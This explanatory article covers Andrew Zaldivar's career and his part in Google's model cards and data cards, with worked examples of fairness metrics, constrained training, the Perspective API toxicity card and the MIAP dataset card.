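# Andrew Zaldivar and model cards: documenting AI models and datasets

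## Who Andrew Zaldivar is and what he has taught developers

Andrew Zaldivar is a researcher and developer advocate at Google, where part of his job is to teach programmers outside the company how to use its tools. He co-wrote the 2019 paper that proposed model cards, which are short structured documents released with trained AI models. A model card describes the model's intended uses, its limits and how well it performs for different groups and conditions. He later helped create data cards, which summarize a dataset's origins, contents, processing, intended uses and known gaps.

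Both respond to a problem with reuse. A trained model is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Anyone with access can then use the finished model, and people were doing so without knowing what its makers had built it for or where it failed. The summary of the model cards paper on Google Research's *Andrew Zaldivar* page, an undated staff profile, mentions two such uses: predicting whether offenders will commit new crimes and predicting health risks. Zaldivar and his co-authors recommended documentation partly to keep models out of settings that do not suit them.

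Developers test a trained model on evaluation data, a set of examples whose right answers they already know. For a model that sorts online comments into toxic and harmless, the false positive rate is the share of harmless comments it flags as toxic, and the false negative rate is the share of toxic comments it passes as harmless. A single accuracy score can hide both. If only 20 of 1,000 comments in the evaluation data are harmless remarks about religion, a model that flags 10 of those 20 has a false positive rate of 50% on that topic, yet these errors lower its overall accuracy by just one percentage point.

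### From neuroscience to Google

Zaldivar earned his doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, in 2014 under Jeffrey Krichmar, according to *Andrew Zaldivar, Ph.D*, his entry in the academic lineage database Neurotree. For his dissertation, *Investigating the Interactions of Neuromodulators*, he built a computer model of how dopamine and serotonin shape competition and cooperation in games. He then used it to study how people react to opponents that adapt to them.

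One of the games was Hawk-Dove, in which two players contest a resource and each can either fight for it or only make a display. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* (Asher, Craig, Zaldivar and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulated player whose dopamine signal represented the expected reward of a move and whose serotonin signal represented its expected cost. The player was more likely to fight when the reward signal was stronger. When the researchers disabled the serotonin system, it fought almost every time.

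His other early subject was crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, often through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The CSAuthors bibliography *Andrew Zaldivar* lists about 17 publications under his name, including a 2010 paper on who these workers were. He and his co-authors had surveyed workers in 2008 and 2009 and reported average earnings of less than $2 an hour.

Other researchers then cited that figure to justify paying similar wages. In a March 2018 article, Zaldivar and five co-authors, one of them a professional crowdworker, explained that they had asked people to stop citing the research. They had reported what a sizable but possibly unrepresentative sample earned and had never endorsed the wage. The data was also eight years out of date by then. People had repeated the number without its caveats, much as people pass along a model without a statement of its intended uses.

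The same article urged researchers to pay crowdworkers at least the minimum wage. The authors argued that most crowdworkers do the tasks for money and that many depend on it. In a 2015 survey by the International Labour Organization, 38% of American respondents on Mechanical Turk called crowdwork their main source of income. US minimum-wage law does not protect these workers because platforms class them as independent contractors, but research ethics often requires more than the law does. Because workers live all over the world, the authors had to choose which minimum wage to use, and they settled on the one at the client's location as a defensible lower limit. They also blamed the platform's design, because a researcher who found that a task took twice as long as planned could top up the pay only one worker at a time, or with command-line tools that few clients knew how to use.

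Zaldivar first worked in Google's Trust and Safety group, where he used machine learning to fight abuse of the company's products. By November 2018 he was signing posts as a developer advocate. *The Data Cards Playbook* (Pushkarna and Zaldivar, 2022) lists him as a Senior Developer Relations Engineer at Google Research. The latest dated record of his affiliation is from October 2025, when *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2025) listed him at Google Research. For that paper, the team gathered cultural items such as dishes, clothing and festivals from 29 countries in 20 languages, and found that two leading models of the time heavily favoured the United States when a question named no country. General web and news searches on his name found no public statement about extreme risks from AI, such as human extinction.

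### Pauses in a coding exercise

Zaldivar's public advocacy focuses on ordinary development work, especially on getting programmers to look at which people a model works poorly for. Zaldivar (2018), in *Introduction to Fairness in Machine Learning*, announced a short self-study module that Google had added to its Machine Learning Crash Course. The module centres on an exercise in a notebook, a document that mixes text with code the reader can run and change. Learners explore a dataset and analyse a model with common tools they may already have.

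The module's unusual feature is a set of FairAware tasks that interrupt the learner. Its makers added them because a learner could easily run every block of code from top to bottom without thinking. At each task, the learner stops and returns to the question of whether the model works worse for some groups than for others. In one, the learner compares the model's performance by gender. This is a small disaggregated evaluation, meaning test results are reported separately for each group or condition instead of as one average. Zaldivar hoped that developers would carry the habit into their own work, but he offered no evidence that they did, and people studying on their own can easily skip the tasks.

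He taught much the same material at conferences. Zaldivar (2019) used notebooks in *Responsible AI practices*, a New York demonstration that April, to teach beginners how to set concrete fairness goals, choose representative data and check a system for unfair biases. That September, in *AI transparency*, he surveyed frameworks for documenting where an AI system comes from, how people should use it and how it performs. O'Reilly's *Andrew Zaldivar* (2019) page lists this as a fifteen-minute session. He also spoke to a general audience that year at the Sonoma Valley Authors Festival.

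### Training a model under fairness limits

In *Setting Fairness Goals with the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization Library*, Zaldivar (2020) explained how to address during training the kind of problem that a disaggregated evaluation can reveal afterward. The library is an add-on to TensorFlow, Google's software framework for building machine-learning systems. Zaldivar signed the post on behalf of the library's team, whose members had devised the methods.

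Ordinary training pushes down one number, usually some measure of total error. With this library the developer still picks a number to push down but also sets limits that the finished model has to respect. Zaldivar's first example, which he borrowed from earlier research, is a model that approves or refuses loans for applicants from two groups, blue and orange. The true positive rate here is the share of people who would repay that the model approves (one minus the false negative rate). In outline, the developer's instruction is:

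- minimize the overall error rate,
- subject to: true positive rate for blue = true positive rate for orange.

Without the second line, the most accurate rule in Zaldivar's illustration refused creditworthy blue applicants much more often than creditworthy orange ones. The second line prevents this disparity, but the resulting rule is somewhat less accurate.

Limits of this kind are hard to train with because a rate is one count divided by another. Training makes tiny adjustments that follow the slope of the error downhill, but a count has no useful slope because it stays flat under a tiny adjustment and then jumps. The library's developers got around this by treating the task as a game between two players. Roughly, one player adjusts the model while the other adjusts the penalties for breaking the limits.

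The post is most useful for explaining how this goes wrong when a developer asks for too much. Suppose the lender also wants equal false positive rates, meaning that the model approves the same share of eventual defaulters in each group. A simple model may be able to meet both demands only by approving a very large share of the defaulters in both groups or by refusing almost everyone who would have repaid, and either would make it nearly useless.

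A subtler failure comes from requiring equal accuracy for every group. Zaldivar imagined a developer who does this for four groups, one of them much harder to classify than the rest. To use invented numbers, suppose the model is right 90%, 88% and 86% of the time for three groups and 62% for the fourth, and no available adjustment improves the fourth. The developer can then meet the requirement only by making the model worse for the other three until all four are at 62%. If the groups are the same size, average accuracy falls from 81.5% to 62%, and the fourth group is no better off.

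Zaldivar's safer alternative was to set a floor, a minimum accuracy that the model must reach for each group separately, for example 75%. The three easier groups already meet it, so the requirement does not push their accuracy down, and the model has to improve only where it is weak. He noted that a developer can still set a floor that no model can reach. He did not discuss another drawback, which is that a model can pass while being right 95% of the time for one group and 75% for another. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on what the model is for, and the developer still has to decide. Zaldivar did write that the right constraints depend on the policy goals and the users in each case, and that the team had therefore avoided offering a fixed menu of fairness rules.

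His worked example of a small group used comments from Wiki talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Only 1.3% of the comments contain terms related to sexuality, and human raters had marked many of those comments as toxic. A model trained on this data without constraints learns to treat the topic as a strong sign of toxicity, so it flags many harmless comments that mention it. The team constrained the false positive rates for four topics (sexuality, gender identity, religion and race) to "within 2%", which could mean a ceiling on each rate or a permitted gap between rates. Zaldivar reported that false positives on the four topics fell significantly while overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

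Such a limit is hard to enforce when few comments mention a group. Models are usually trained on small batches, and a batch of 128 comments would contain, on average, fewer than two that mention sexuality, far too few to estimate any rate reliably. Zaldivar advised keeping the original dataset for minimizing error and using a second, rebalanced dataset, with a larger share of each group, to enforce the limits.

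The last example in the post, about a model that detects smiles in photographs, shows how easily people confuse the two error rates. Zaldivar correctly defined the false positive rate as the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling. He then wrongly suggested that comparing this rate across age groups would reveal whether the model misses older people's smiles. A missed smile is a false negative, and a model could miss half of all older people's smiles even if its false positive rates for young and old were identical. The example also does not match its heading, "Intersectionality", because the check he described splits the photographs by age or by sex rather than testing the model on people who share two or more characteristics, such as older men.

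### Five steps and two documents

Four months later, Zaldivar and Tulsee Doshi, then a product lead for responsible AI at Google, placed these techniques in a longer sequence in *Responsible AI with TensorFlow* (Doshi and Zaldivar, 2020). They divided development into five steps and attached questions and tools to each. The table gives one question and one tool or document from each step.

| Step | A question for the developer | A tool or document |
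|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the problem | What are the consequences for the user when it fails? | A guidebook on designing AI around people |
| 2. Collect and prepare data | Who does my dataset represent? | Data card |
| 3. Build and train | How do I think about fairness while training? | Constrained optimization library |
| 4. Evaluate | How does my model perform across my user base? | Fairness Indicators, which computes common fairness measures |
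| 5. Deploy and monitor | How does it perform in different scenarios? | Model card |

Doshi and Zaldivar expected developers to move back and forth between the steps. One of their examples is a model that screens people for a disease. At the first step, its makers should notice that it may work differently for children and adults. At the fifth, they should remember that a model that worked at release may stop working in a pandemic.

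A data card, a kind of transparency report on the dataset, comes at the second step. Their example described recordings of Colombian Spanish speakers, which a Google team had collected to help researchers working on speech technology in regions with few such resources. The model card comes at the end, when the model goes out to users, policy makers and developers who inherit it without having helped build it. That order makes sense for a document that reports test results, but a team that starts writing only at the fifth step will have to reconstruct what it decided about intended use at the first. Doshi and Zaldivar planned to make this easier by linking model cards to software that records each stage of development as it happens.

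They wrote that unfair results often stem from older social bias, and that besides the toolkit a company needs policy and design changes, rigorous review and a more diverse group of decision-makers. Nearly all of the post is about software, with one paragraph on these other points after the last tool.

### What developers learn on the job

Zaldivar was later one of seven co-authors of *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (Madaio, Kapania and colleagues, 2024), a study of how this kind of teaching works in practice. They interviewed 16 AI practitioners and 24 people who had created training for them, across 16 organizations. Most interviewees had learned about responsible AI at work, often by searching for material themselves. Some worried about the quality of what they found, and one pointed out that a newcomer might not know which terms to look up.

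The training tended to be computational. Courses commonly taught people to measure a model's performance for different demographic groups, partly because engineers are comfortable with code and partly because a teacher can mark code right or wrong. Several educators had misgivings about this. One, who used an exercise in removing gender bias from a language model's representations of words, feared learners would conclude they could solve gender bias with "some linear algebra". But the educator added that without such training people might not care about the subject at all.

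Many educators and practitioners wanted more attention to how a system affects people in a particular social setting, and more practice in raising concerns with colleagues and managers. Educators tended to think that live discussion in small groups suited those subjects best. Their employers wanted quick training that could reach many staff, which favoured self-study. The 2018 fairness module was self-study in a code notebook, and its FairAware pauses look like an attempt to fit some reflection into that format.

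These findings come from a narrow group. Of the 40 participants, 35 were in the United States, most worked in technology companies, and all the practitioners already had some experience of responsible AI. Madaio and colleagues relied on what people told them about courses and did not analyse the course materials. They also disclosed that all seven of them were working, or had worked, as researchers at a large technology company, and that many had helped to build the kind of tools and training their interviewees criticized.

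The researchers found that courses emphasized procedure as well as computation. They taught staff how to complete a company's review process or use a particular toolkit, and the researchers named model cards and data cards among those toolkits. One educator compared this to the daily stand-up meeting in software teams, which is judged by whether it took place, regardless of the result. A team could meet that standard by filling in every section of a model card without changing the model.

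## How to write a model card

Nine people, including Zaldivar, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, wrote the paper that proposed model cards. They presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019.

### The argument for a standard record

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, started from the observation that some models made many more errors on particular groups of people, and that outsiders discovered this only after the models were in use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) later tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender and reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

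A customer could not have learned this in advance, because the existing documentation gave very little information about a model's performance. An employer choosing between two models had no basis for comparison, and a person wrongly treated by a model had nothing to cite in a complaint.

Other industries already had standard ways to test products and report the results. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets that show how a part performs under set conditions. People working in car safety and medicine had also learned to look at different groups of people separately. Crash testers introduced dummies modelled on women only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring drug makers to break down trial results by age, race and gender. Mitchell and colleagues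 concluded that a released model should come with a similar record of one to two pages.

The comparison with components is limited because a model's error rate can change with the people it is used on, whereas a resistor behaves much the same in any circuit that stays within its rated conditions. The figures on a card are therefore a good guide only for people and conditions that resemble the evaluation data, which is why so much of the format covers who and what the team tested.

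Zaldivar and his co-authors also hoped that developers would publish cards voluntarily, because better-informed customers could then pick the model that suited them. This gives developers with good results a reason to publish, but it discourages those whose models do badly for one group.

Two earlier proposals shaped the format. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and others proposed earlier in 2018, covers the data that goes into a model, and model cards were meant to complement it. The other proposal came from medicine, where reviewers kept finding that published studies of risk-prediction models left out essential details. In response, Collins, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) introduced TRIPOD, a 22-item checklist for such studies, in *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*. Its item on performance calls for measures with confidence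 intervals but does not mention demographic groups. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) replaced the checklist with a 27-item version that covers machine learning, partly because of growing concern about fairness.

### From intended use to training data

A card has nine sections. The first, Model Details, lists who built the model and when, its type, version and licence, and where to send questions. The version number lets readers match a known fault to the right model. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" does not expect companies to reveal proprietary training methods in this section.

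Intended Use comes next, and most later choices depend on it. The writer names the tasks and users the developers had in mind, then the uses that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of an out-of-scope entry from warning labels on food and toys. The entry is most useful when it is specific enough to follow, like their example "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). To write it, the team has to guess what outsiders will be tempted to try.

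Under Factors, the writer lists whatever could make the model work better or worse, including groups of people, instruments such as cameras and microphones, and environments. Dim light or humid air, for example, can make face detection less accurate. The writer gives the factors that probably matter and the factors the team tested, and explains any differences. A team that did not test for skin type because it had no data on it must say so.

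For sorting people into groups, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends datasets in which people stated their own race or gender. If such data isn't available, the labels should be clearly marked as someone else's perception. The paper also advises developers to consult privacy and legal experts about which traits they can responsibly infer.

Many models produce a score, and the developer sets a decision threshold above which the score counts as a yes. The Metrics section states this threshold and the reason for it, because the choice affects which errors the model makes. Raising the threshold for "smiling", for example, means fewer faces are wrongly labeled as smiling but more smiles are missed. On a digital card, a slider would ideally let readers see how the errors change as the threshold moves.

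The writer also decides which error rates to report. In the smiling example, the false positive rate is the share of faces not smiling that the model labels "smiling", and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels "not smiling". The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the same share for "not smiling" labels.

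To see how much this choice matters, suppose a team tests a smile detector on 100 faces from each of two groups, and the detector misclassifies 10% of the smiling faces and 10% of the unsmiling faces in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | 20 | 80 |
| Unsmiling faces | 80 | 20 |
| False negative rate | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| False positive rate | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
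| False discovery rate | 8 of 26 (31%) | 2 of 74 (3%) |
| False omission rate | 2 of 74 (3%) | 8 of 26 (31%) |

A card that gave only the false positive and false negative rates would show no disparity. Adding the false discovery rate would show that a "smiling" prediction is more than ten times as likely to be wrong in group A as in group B, while the false omission rate would make group B look worse off. All the figures are correct, and the disparities arise only because more people in group B are smiling. Mitchell and colleagues recommended listing all four rates and explaining which ones the developers prioritized. They pointed out that people who run a surveillance system may want few misses, while people under surveillance may want few false alarms.

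"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also recommends confidence intervals, which show how far a result could be off because the test was small. Two errors in 20 faces is a rate of 10%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 3% to 30%. Eight errors in 80 faces is also 10%, but the interval is narrower, from about 5% to 19%.

The section on evaluation data names the datasets, the reasons for choosing them and any processing the team did before testing. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends including public datasets, which other people can use to repeat the tests, and testing on more than the typical user. If a company builds a model for a workplace where the staff are much alike, it could use one test set that matches the staff and another with people the model may handle less well, such as children and the elderly.

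Ideally, the writer would describe the training data as fully as the evaluation data. If the training data is proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks only for basic details, such as how the data is distributed across groups. This makes it easier for a company to publish a card, but a reader who sees a disparity in the results may be unable to find out where it came from.

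### Single-group and intersectional results

The writer reports the test results under Quantitative Analyses, first for each factor separately and then for combinations of factors, such as age and gender.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* illustrates the need to evaluate models on combinations of groups with a lawsuit, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), in which five Black women sued the carmaker in federal court in Missouri. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made the case well known. Her 1989 paper, *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, reports that General Motors hired no Black women before 1964, and that all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off workers by seniority. The plaintiffs argued that the seniority system prolonged the effects of the earlier discrimination.

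The court would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two. It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had employed women, all of them white, before 1964. It also dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company.

Mitchell and colleagues described the dispute as one over hiring, in which white women got the secretarial jobs, Black men got the factory jobs and Black women had no chance of employment. That is inaccurate, since the company did hire Black women after 1964 and the dispute was over how they lost their jobs. The statistical lesson still holds, because figures for women and for Black workers can each look acceptable while Black women fare badly.

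The same thing can happen in a model's test results. Suppose a model errs on 18% of older men and 18% of younger women, but on only 2% of younger men and 2% of older women. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 10% for men, for women, for older people and for younger people. A card that reported results only by gender and by age separately would show no difference.

Each split leaves fewer people in each group. Two genders, two age bands and six skin types make 24 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 faces would have about 42 in each, even if they were evenly spread. Crenshaw described a similar difficulty in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, where the court limited a Black woman to statistics about Black women alone. The company was only two promotions of Black women short of the expected number, so the court refused to infer discrimination. A team cannot report every combination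 reliably, so it has to choose those that matter most for the intended use and collect enough examples of each.

The last two sections, after the results, are Ethical Considerations and Caveats and Recommendations. Ethical Considerations covers any sensitive data, any use in decisions about health or safety, possible harms, and what the team did to reduce those harms, such as training under fairness constraints. If the team considered a harm but cannot estimate how likely or serious it is, the team should say so in the card. Caveats and Recommendations covers any other concerns, especially groups missing from the evaluation data and further tests that the results call for.

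### The smile detector

The paper includes two finished cards. One covers a smile detector that the authors trained and tested on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The detector's intended uses include finding smiling photos and describing pictures to blind people. Detecting emotions is out of scope, because the people who labelled the photographs judged only whether a face appeared to be smiling.

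"Model Cards for Model Reporting" reported all four error rates by age and gender. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so when the model labelled someone as smiling, it was more likely to be wrong if that person was an older man. The model also missed a larger share of smiles among men than among women. The paper suggested that the model might suit an app that picks out fun moments, but not one for a diverse group of users, and that further training on pictures of older men might help.

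As the invented example showed, a high false discovery rate can mean that few people in a group are smiling. More training pictures would not necessarily fix that. A reader can check for this by looking at the false positive rate for older men, which the card also charts. The card's definitions are of little help because they garble the false discovery and false omission rates, describing the false discovery rate as a share of "not smiling" predictions.

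The card has no results by skin type because CelebA has no labels for it, although *Gender Shades* had just shown how large the differences in accuracy between skin types could be. The card lists skin type as a relevant factor and, as the format requires, discloses under the caveats that it was not tested. A careful reader will see the gap, but a buyer still cannot tell whether the model works on darker skin.

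### The toxicity scorer

The other card describes the toxicity model in Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how toxic a comment is likely to seem. Jigsaw intended the model to help human moderators and give feedback to people writing comments. Fully automated moderation was out of scope.

The card compares version 1 of the model with version 5. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual". Users had already noticed the problem, and Engadget reported that the service rated "I am a gay black woman" as 87% toxic. The model had learned to treat these words as signs of abuse, as in Zaldivar's Wiki example. Version 5, which Jigsaw had trained to reduce this bias, performed much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues argued that a card at launch might have exposed the problem earlier, though it could have done so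 only if the team had thought to test those words.

The metric on this card, pinned AUC, has a weakness. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Pinned AUC calculates this on a mixture in which half the comments mention a particular group and half come from the test set as a whole.

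Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw showed how this can mislead in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019). One of them, Vasserman, also co-wrote the model cards paper. On test data with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, the score for "gay" was 0.87 in version 1 and 0.96 in version 6. The team then deleted a random half of the harmless comments containing "gay", and version 1's score rose to 0.91 although the model had not changed.

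The bias consists largely of harmless comments about gay people scoring as high as toxic comments about other things. If the test includes fewer of those harmless comments, the comparisons that reveal the bias count for less in the average. The example card used balanced, artificially generated sentences, so its results probably aren't distorted in this way. Real comments are rarely balanced, and Borkan and colleagues recommended reporting the different kinds of comparison separately.

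Mitchell and colleagues used Perspective's model to argue that every release needs an updated card, and Perspective's later history shows how a card can fall behind its model. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. They credited Jigsaw with publishing model cards and its own bias tests, which was unusual for a commercial provider. But Jigsaw also retrained the model without providing a changelog or letting users stay on an older version. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text snippets for testing language models, the number rated toxic fell by 49%.

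Hartmann and colleagues also found that the instructions for labelling the training data didn't match the public definition of toxicity. That definition, which the card repeats, describes a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. But the instructions let people mark a comment as toxic if either part applied. Jigsaw will shut the service down on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to test the model.

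### The Model Card Toolkit

Writing a model card takes a lot of work, and in July 2020 Google released the Model Card Toolkit, free software to reduce the work. The toolkit has a machine-readable list of the fields in a card and a template that turns the completed fields into a web page. It can also fill in some fields automatically, using records that Google's TensorFlow Extended software keeps while a team builds a model. Fang and Miao (2020) thanked Zaldivar, among others, in *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting*.

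TensorFlow's *Model Card* guide lists what the toolkit takes from those records: the model's name and version, charts of how many examples each dataset has from each group, and charts of performance by group. The writer chooses which charts to show and supplies the intended uses, limitations, trade-offs and ethical considerations. Teams that used other software could use the field list and template, but the toolkit couldn't fill in the fields automatically.

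Google no longer maintains the toolkit. It handed the project to volunteers, as codesue announced in *Model Card Toolkit is now part of TFX Addons*. The code last changed in July 2023, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, and the owner made the repository read-only on September 27, 2024. The volunteers' wider project is also closed to changes, according to PT-Edge's *tfx-addons* entry. People can still download the code, but fixes are unlikely. Google's undated *Model Cards* page still calls the toolkit "a valuable tool". NVIDIA's newer Model Card Generator works differently, drafting a card from a project's existing code and documents, as Classmethod described in *Detecting Documentation Gaps Before AI Model Release*.

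### Who checks the writer

Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its writer's honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, whether intentional or not. In the smile example, a writer could hide a disparity just by leaving out two correct numbers.

Zaldivar and his coauthors had no evidence yet that cards changed anyone's decisions, and they left how readers interpret and use cards to future research. They expected developers to have already decided, after careful review, that a model's likely benefits outweighed its risks, and they did not intend the card to settle whether the model should be released.

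For these reasons they wanted other checks alongside the card, including third-party audits, deliberate attempts to make the model fail, and better ways for users to report problems. An auditor with access to the model and a public test set can repeat the measurements on a card and also test the model on groups that the writer left out.

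## How to document a dataset with a data card

Mitchell and colleagues had left open how readers would use a model card, and a later Google project addressed that question for datasets. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe a way to document datasets that starts with readers and the decisions they have to make. The researchers treated the document as a product by finding out what readers needed, testing drafts on them and revising.

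*Datasheets for Datasets* already gave dataset creators a list of questions. Pushkarna and her co-authors wanted a format that teams could adapt to different kinds of data while keeping the cards comparable. Over 24 months they worked with 12 Google teams on 22 cards, covering images, text, audio, video and tables. Nine outsiders, from fields such as law, policy and academia, marked up printed drafts. They also surveyed 191 employees to learn which topics mattered most to people in different jobs.

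The researchers also brought together 30 experts from 16 teams for three days. The experts quickly gave examples of bad documentation but could not name any that was excellent. A common complaint across the studies was that documents meant to make AI transparent were hard to understand.

### Choose the readers

The framework divides people into three groups. Producers create a dataset or its documentation. Agents are people, such as engineers, product managers, lawyers or investigative journalists, who read the documentation and decide whether or how they or others will use the dataset. Users are people who use products built on the data.

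Producers tended to imagine readers like themselves, with deep technical knowledge and experience of similar datasets, but few agents fit that description. Pushkarna and colleagues also found that when expertise in a group is uneven, whoever understands the dataset best makes the decision, and the others' concerns can go unaddressed. A card should therefore be clear to the least expert agent while letting the rest find more detail. Readers also look for different information in the same card. In an example from Google's *Module 3*, a lesson on filling in data cards, a compliance officer deciding whether to use a dataset looks at its licences, while an engineer looks at the technical stack.

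Data cards are for agents who have technical expertise or can call on someone who does. This audience is narrower than the one for model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues also meant for people affected by a model. The preprint "restricted" data cards to the narrower audience, and Pushkarna and colleagues softened the word to "suggest" in the published version. They argued that users need quite different explanations, placed inside the product, and recommended separate documents for them.

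Limiting the intended readers makes the cards easier to write, but it leaves some people out. Someone whose photograph is in a dataset counts as a producer under the framework, because they contributed data, and probably as a user too. But they are not an intended reader of the card, and the paper does not design the separate document that would serve them.

### Turn topics into questions

The template covers 31 themes, including who paid for the dataset, where the data came from, how long the owners will keep it, how people labelled it, and what typical and unusual examples look like. Few datasets need all 31, so a team picks the ones its readers need and adds questions for its own kind of data. The survey's detailed results could have helped other teams choose, but the paper leaves them out.

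The team then asks about each theme at three levels of detail, which the paper calls telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. The answers appear in rows on the finished card, with detail increasing from left to right. The paper's worked example is sensitive human attributes, and the card for MIAP, a Google dataset of photographs with boxes drawn around the people in them, shows example answers.

A telescope is a broad question that applies to almost any dataset. Here the question is whether the data contains sensitive attributes and, if so, which ones from a list that includes race, age, religion and disability. The MIAP card lists gender and age. People can use such answers to search a large collection of cards, and a writer who answers "no" can skip the follow-up questions.

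A periscope is a factual question about a particular dataset, such as whether the team collected an attribute on purpose or whether someone could infer it from other information. A list of names can reveal gender even if nobody recorded it. The MIAP team collected both attributes on purpose. According to the card, only 2.0% of the boxes show someone labelled "older", which a researcher testing a system on older people would want to know. Software can often fill in answers to periscopes.

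A microscope question covers reasons and consequences, in this case why the team included the attributes and how that might affect the dataset's use. According to the MIAP card, the labels let researchers check whether a model works equally well for different groups. Annotators judged gender and age by appearance, so a label may not match how a person identifies. The card therefore warns against using the data to build gender or age classifiers.

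Pushkarna and colleagues found that telescope questions were the easiest to answer and the least useful. Microscope questions were the hardest, because producers had to explain things they knew but had never written down. If the MIAP card answered only the telescope questions, readers would learn that gender labels exist, but not who assigned them or why.

### Follow one topic through the dataset's life

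For topics that matter at every stage, the paper offers a checklist called OFTEn, named after its five stages: origins, factuals, transformations, experience and "n=1", meaning a single example. The paper applies it to consent, and the table lists some of its questions.

| Stage | What the team or its readers do | Questions about consent |
|---|---|---|
| Origins | Plan the dataset and choose sources | Who set the terms, and when do they expire? |
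| Factuals | Count and describe the data | How many data points came with consent? |
| Transformations | Clean, filter and label the data | What changes do the terms permit? When can people withdraw? |
| Experience | Use the dataset | Who may use it, and for what? When must the team ask again? |
| N=1 | Look at single examples | Can the team show a consent form, or a data point with partial consent? |

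A yes-or-no question about consent would leave out most of this information. For example, if speakers agreed to let their voice recordings be used for five years of academic research, "yes" would be true but would mislead a company that wanted to build a commercial product, or a university that downloaded the recordings in year six. The experience stage also gives the team a place to record problems that people run into after release, so somebody has to keep the card up to date.

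### Have reviewers rate the card

At first, the researchers gave each new card to two reviewers who did not know the dataset. Their comments were often too vague to act on. The researchers then collected 98 concepts that experts used to judge datasets and documentation, set aside 21 about usability and user experience, and grouped the rest into five dimensions:

- **Accountability:** whether the producers took responsibility and explained their decisions.
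- **Utility or use:** whether readers can tell if the dataset suits their task.
- **Quality:** how sound and complete the dataset is, in terms many readers can follow.
- **Impact or consequences of use:** what good and bad results to expect.
- **Risk and recommendations:** the known dangers and limits, and what readers could do about them.

Reviewers rate the card on each dimension from "Poor" to "Outstanding", give their evidence and propose a next step. One reviewer rated a card "Average" for utility because it named the model the dataset was meant to test but didn't explain what the model did. The producers could fix this by adding a few sentences about the model.

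Reviewers found this kind of feedback easier to give, and several felt more confident in their judgments. But a reviewer who sees only the card cannot catch an answer that is plausible but false.

### Where data cards go wrong

Pushkarna and colleagues worked with more than 18 producers and interviewed ten people to check their own observations. They found that producers often started from a finished card for a similar dataset instead of the blank template. This saved time, but it also spread inaccurate answers from one card to the next. A reader might suspect copying when two cards use identical wording for something that should differ, such as how each team checked its labels.

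Newer software deliberately borrows from other cards. In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) built a system that drafts a card from a dataset's paper and web page, then uses similar cards to help fill the empty fields. It borrows intended uses and limitations, though not names or contact details. Intended uses and limitations can easily differ between two datasets that look alike. Two AI models graded the resulting data cards above ones that people had compiled, but two groups of human graders preferred the human-made cards. The first group gave the human-made cards an average of 3.59 out of 5 and the software's 3.34, and the second gave them 3.70 and 2.74.

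Producers also deleted questions that did not apply to their dataset and reworded others. These changes are reasonable for a single card, but they make cards hard to compare. If a card has no section on consent, a reader cannot tell whether the dataset has no data about people or whether the card was copied from an earlier one that had already lost the question. Producers can avoid this by keeping the question and explaining why it does not apply.

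The answer "N/A" causes similar confusion because producers also used it when they were unsure. A reader may think the question is irrelevant when in fact nobody checked or the company is keeping the answer secret. "We did not check" is a more useful answer, and workshop participants considered known gaps as important as known facts. Teams that wrote several cards got better at describing what they did not know.

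The other common problem was leaving the card until last. Teams that did this felt the card was a lot of extra work, and by then they could no longer easily change the dataset. Both of the paper's case studies show this.

### Two datasets and their cards

The first case is MIAP, a dataset made to help researchers test whether computer vision systems treat people fairly. Its makers began the data card only after finishing the dataset, when Google's internal reviewers recommended one. They knew the data well, but their knowledge was scattered across several documents, and pulling it together took a few days.

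The paper describes the dataset as 100,000 boxes over 30,000 images, but the card lists 100,000 images and 454,331 boxes. The paper's figures seem to cover only the boxes the team added to an older dataset, since the card lists almost 100,000 new boxes over 30,474 images.

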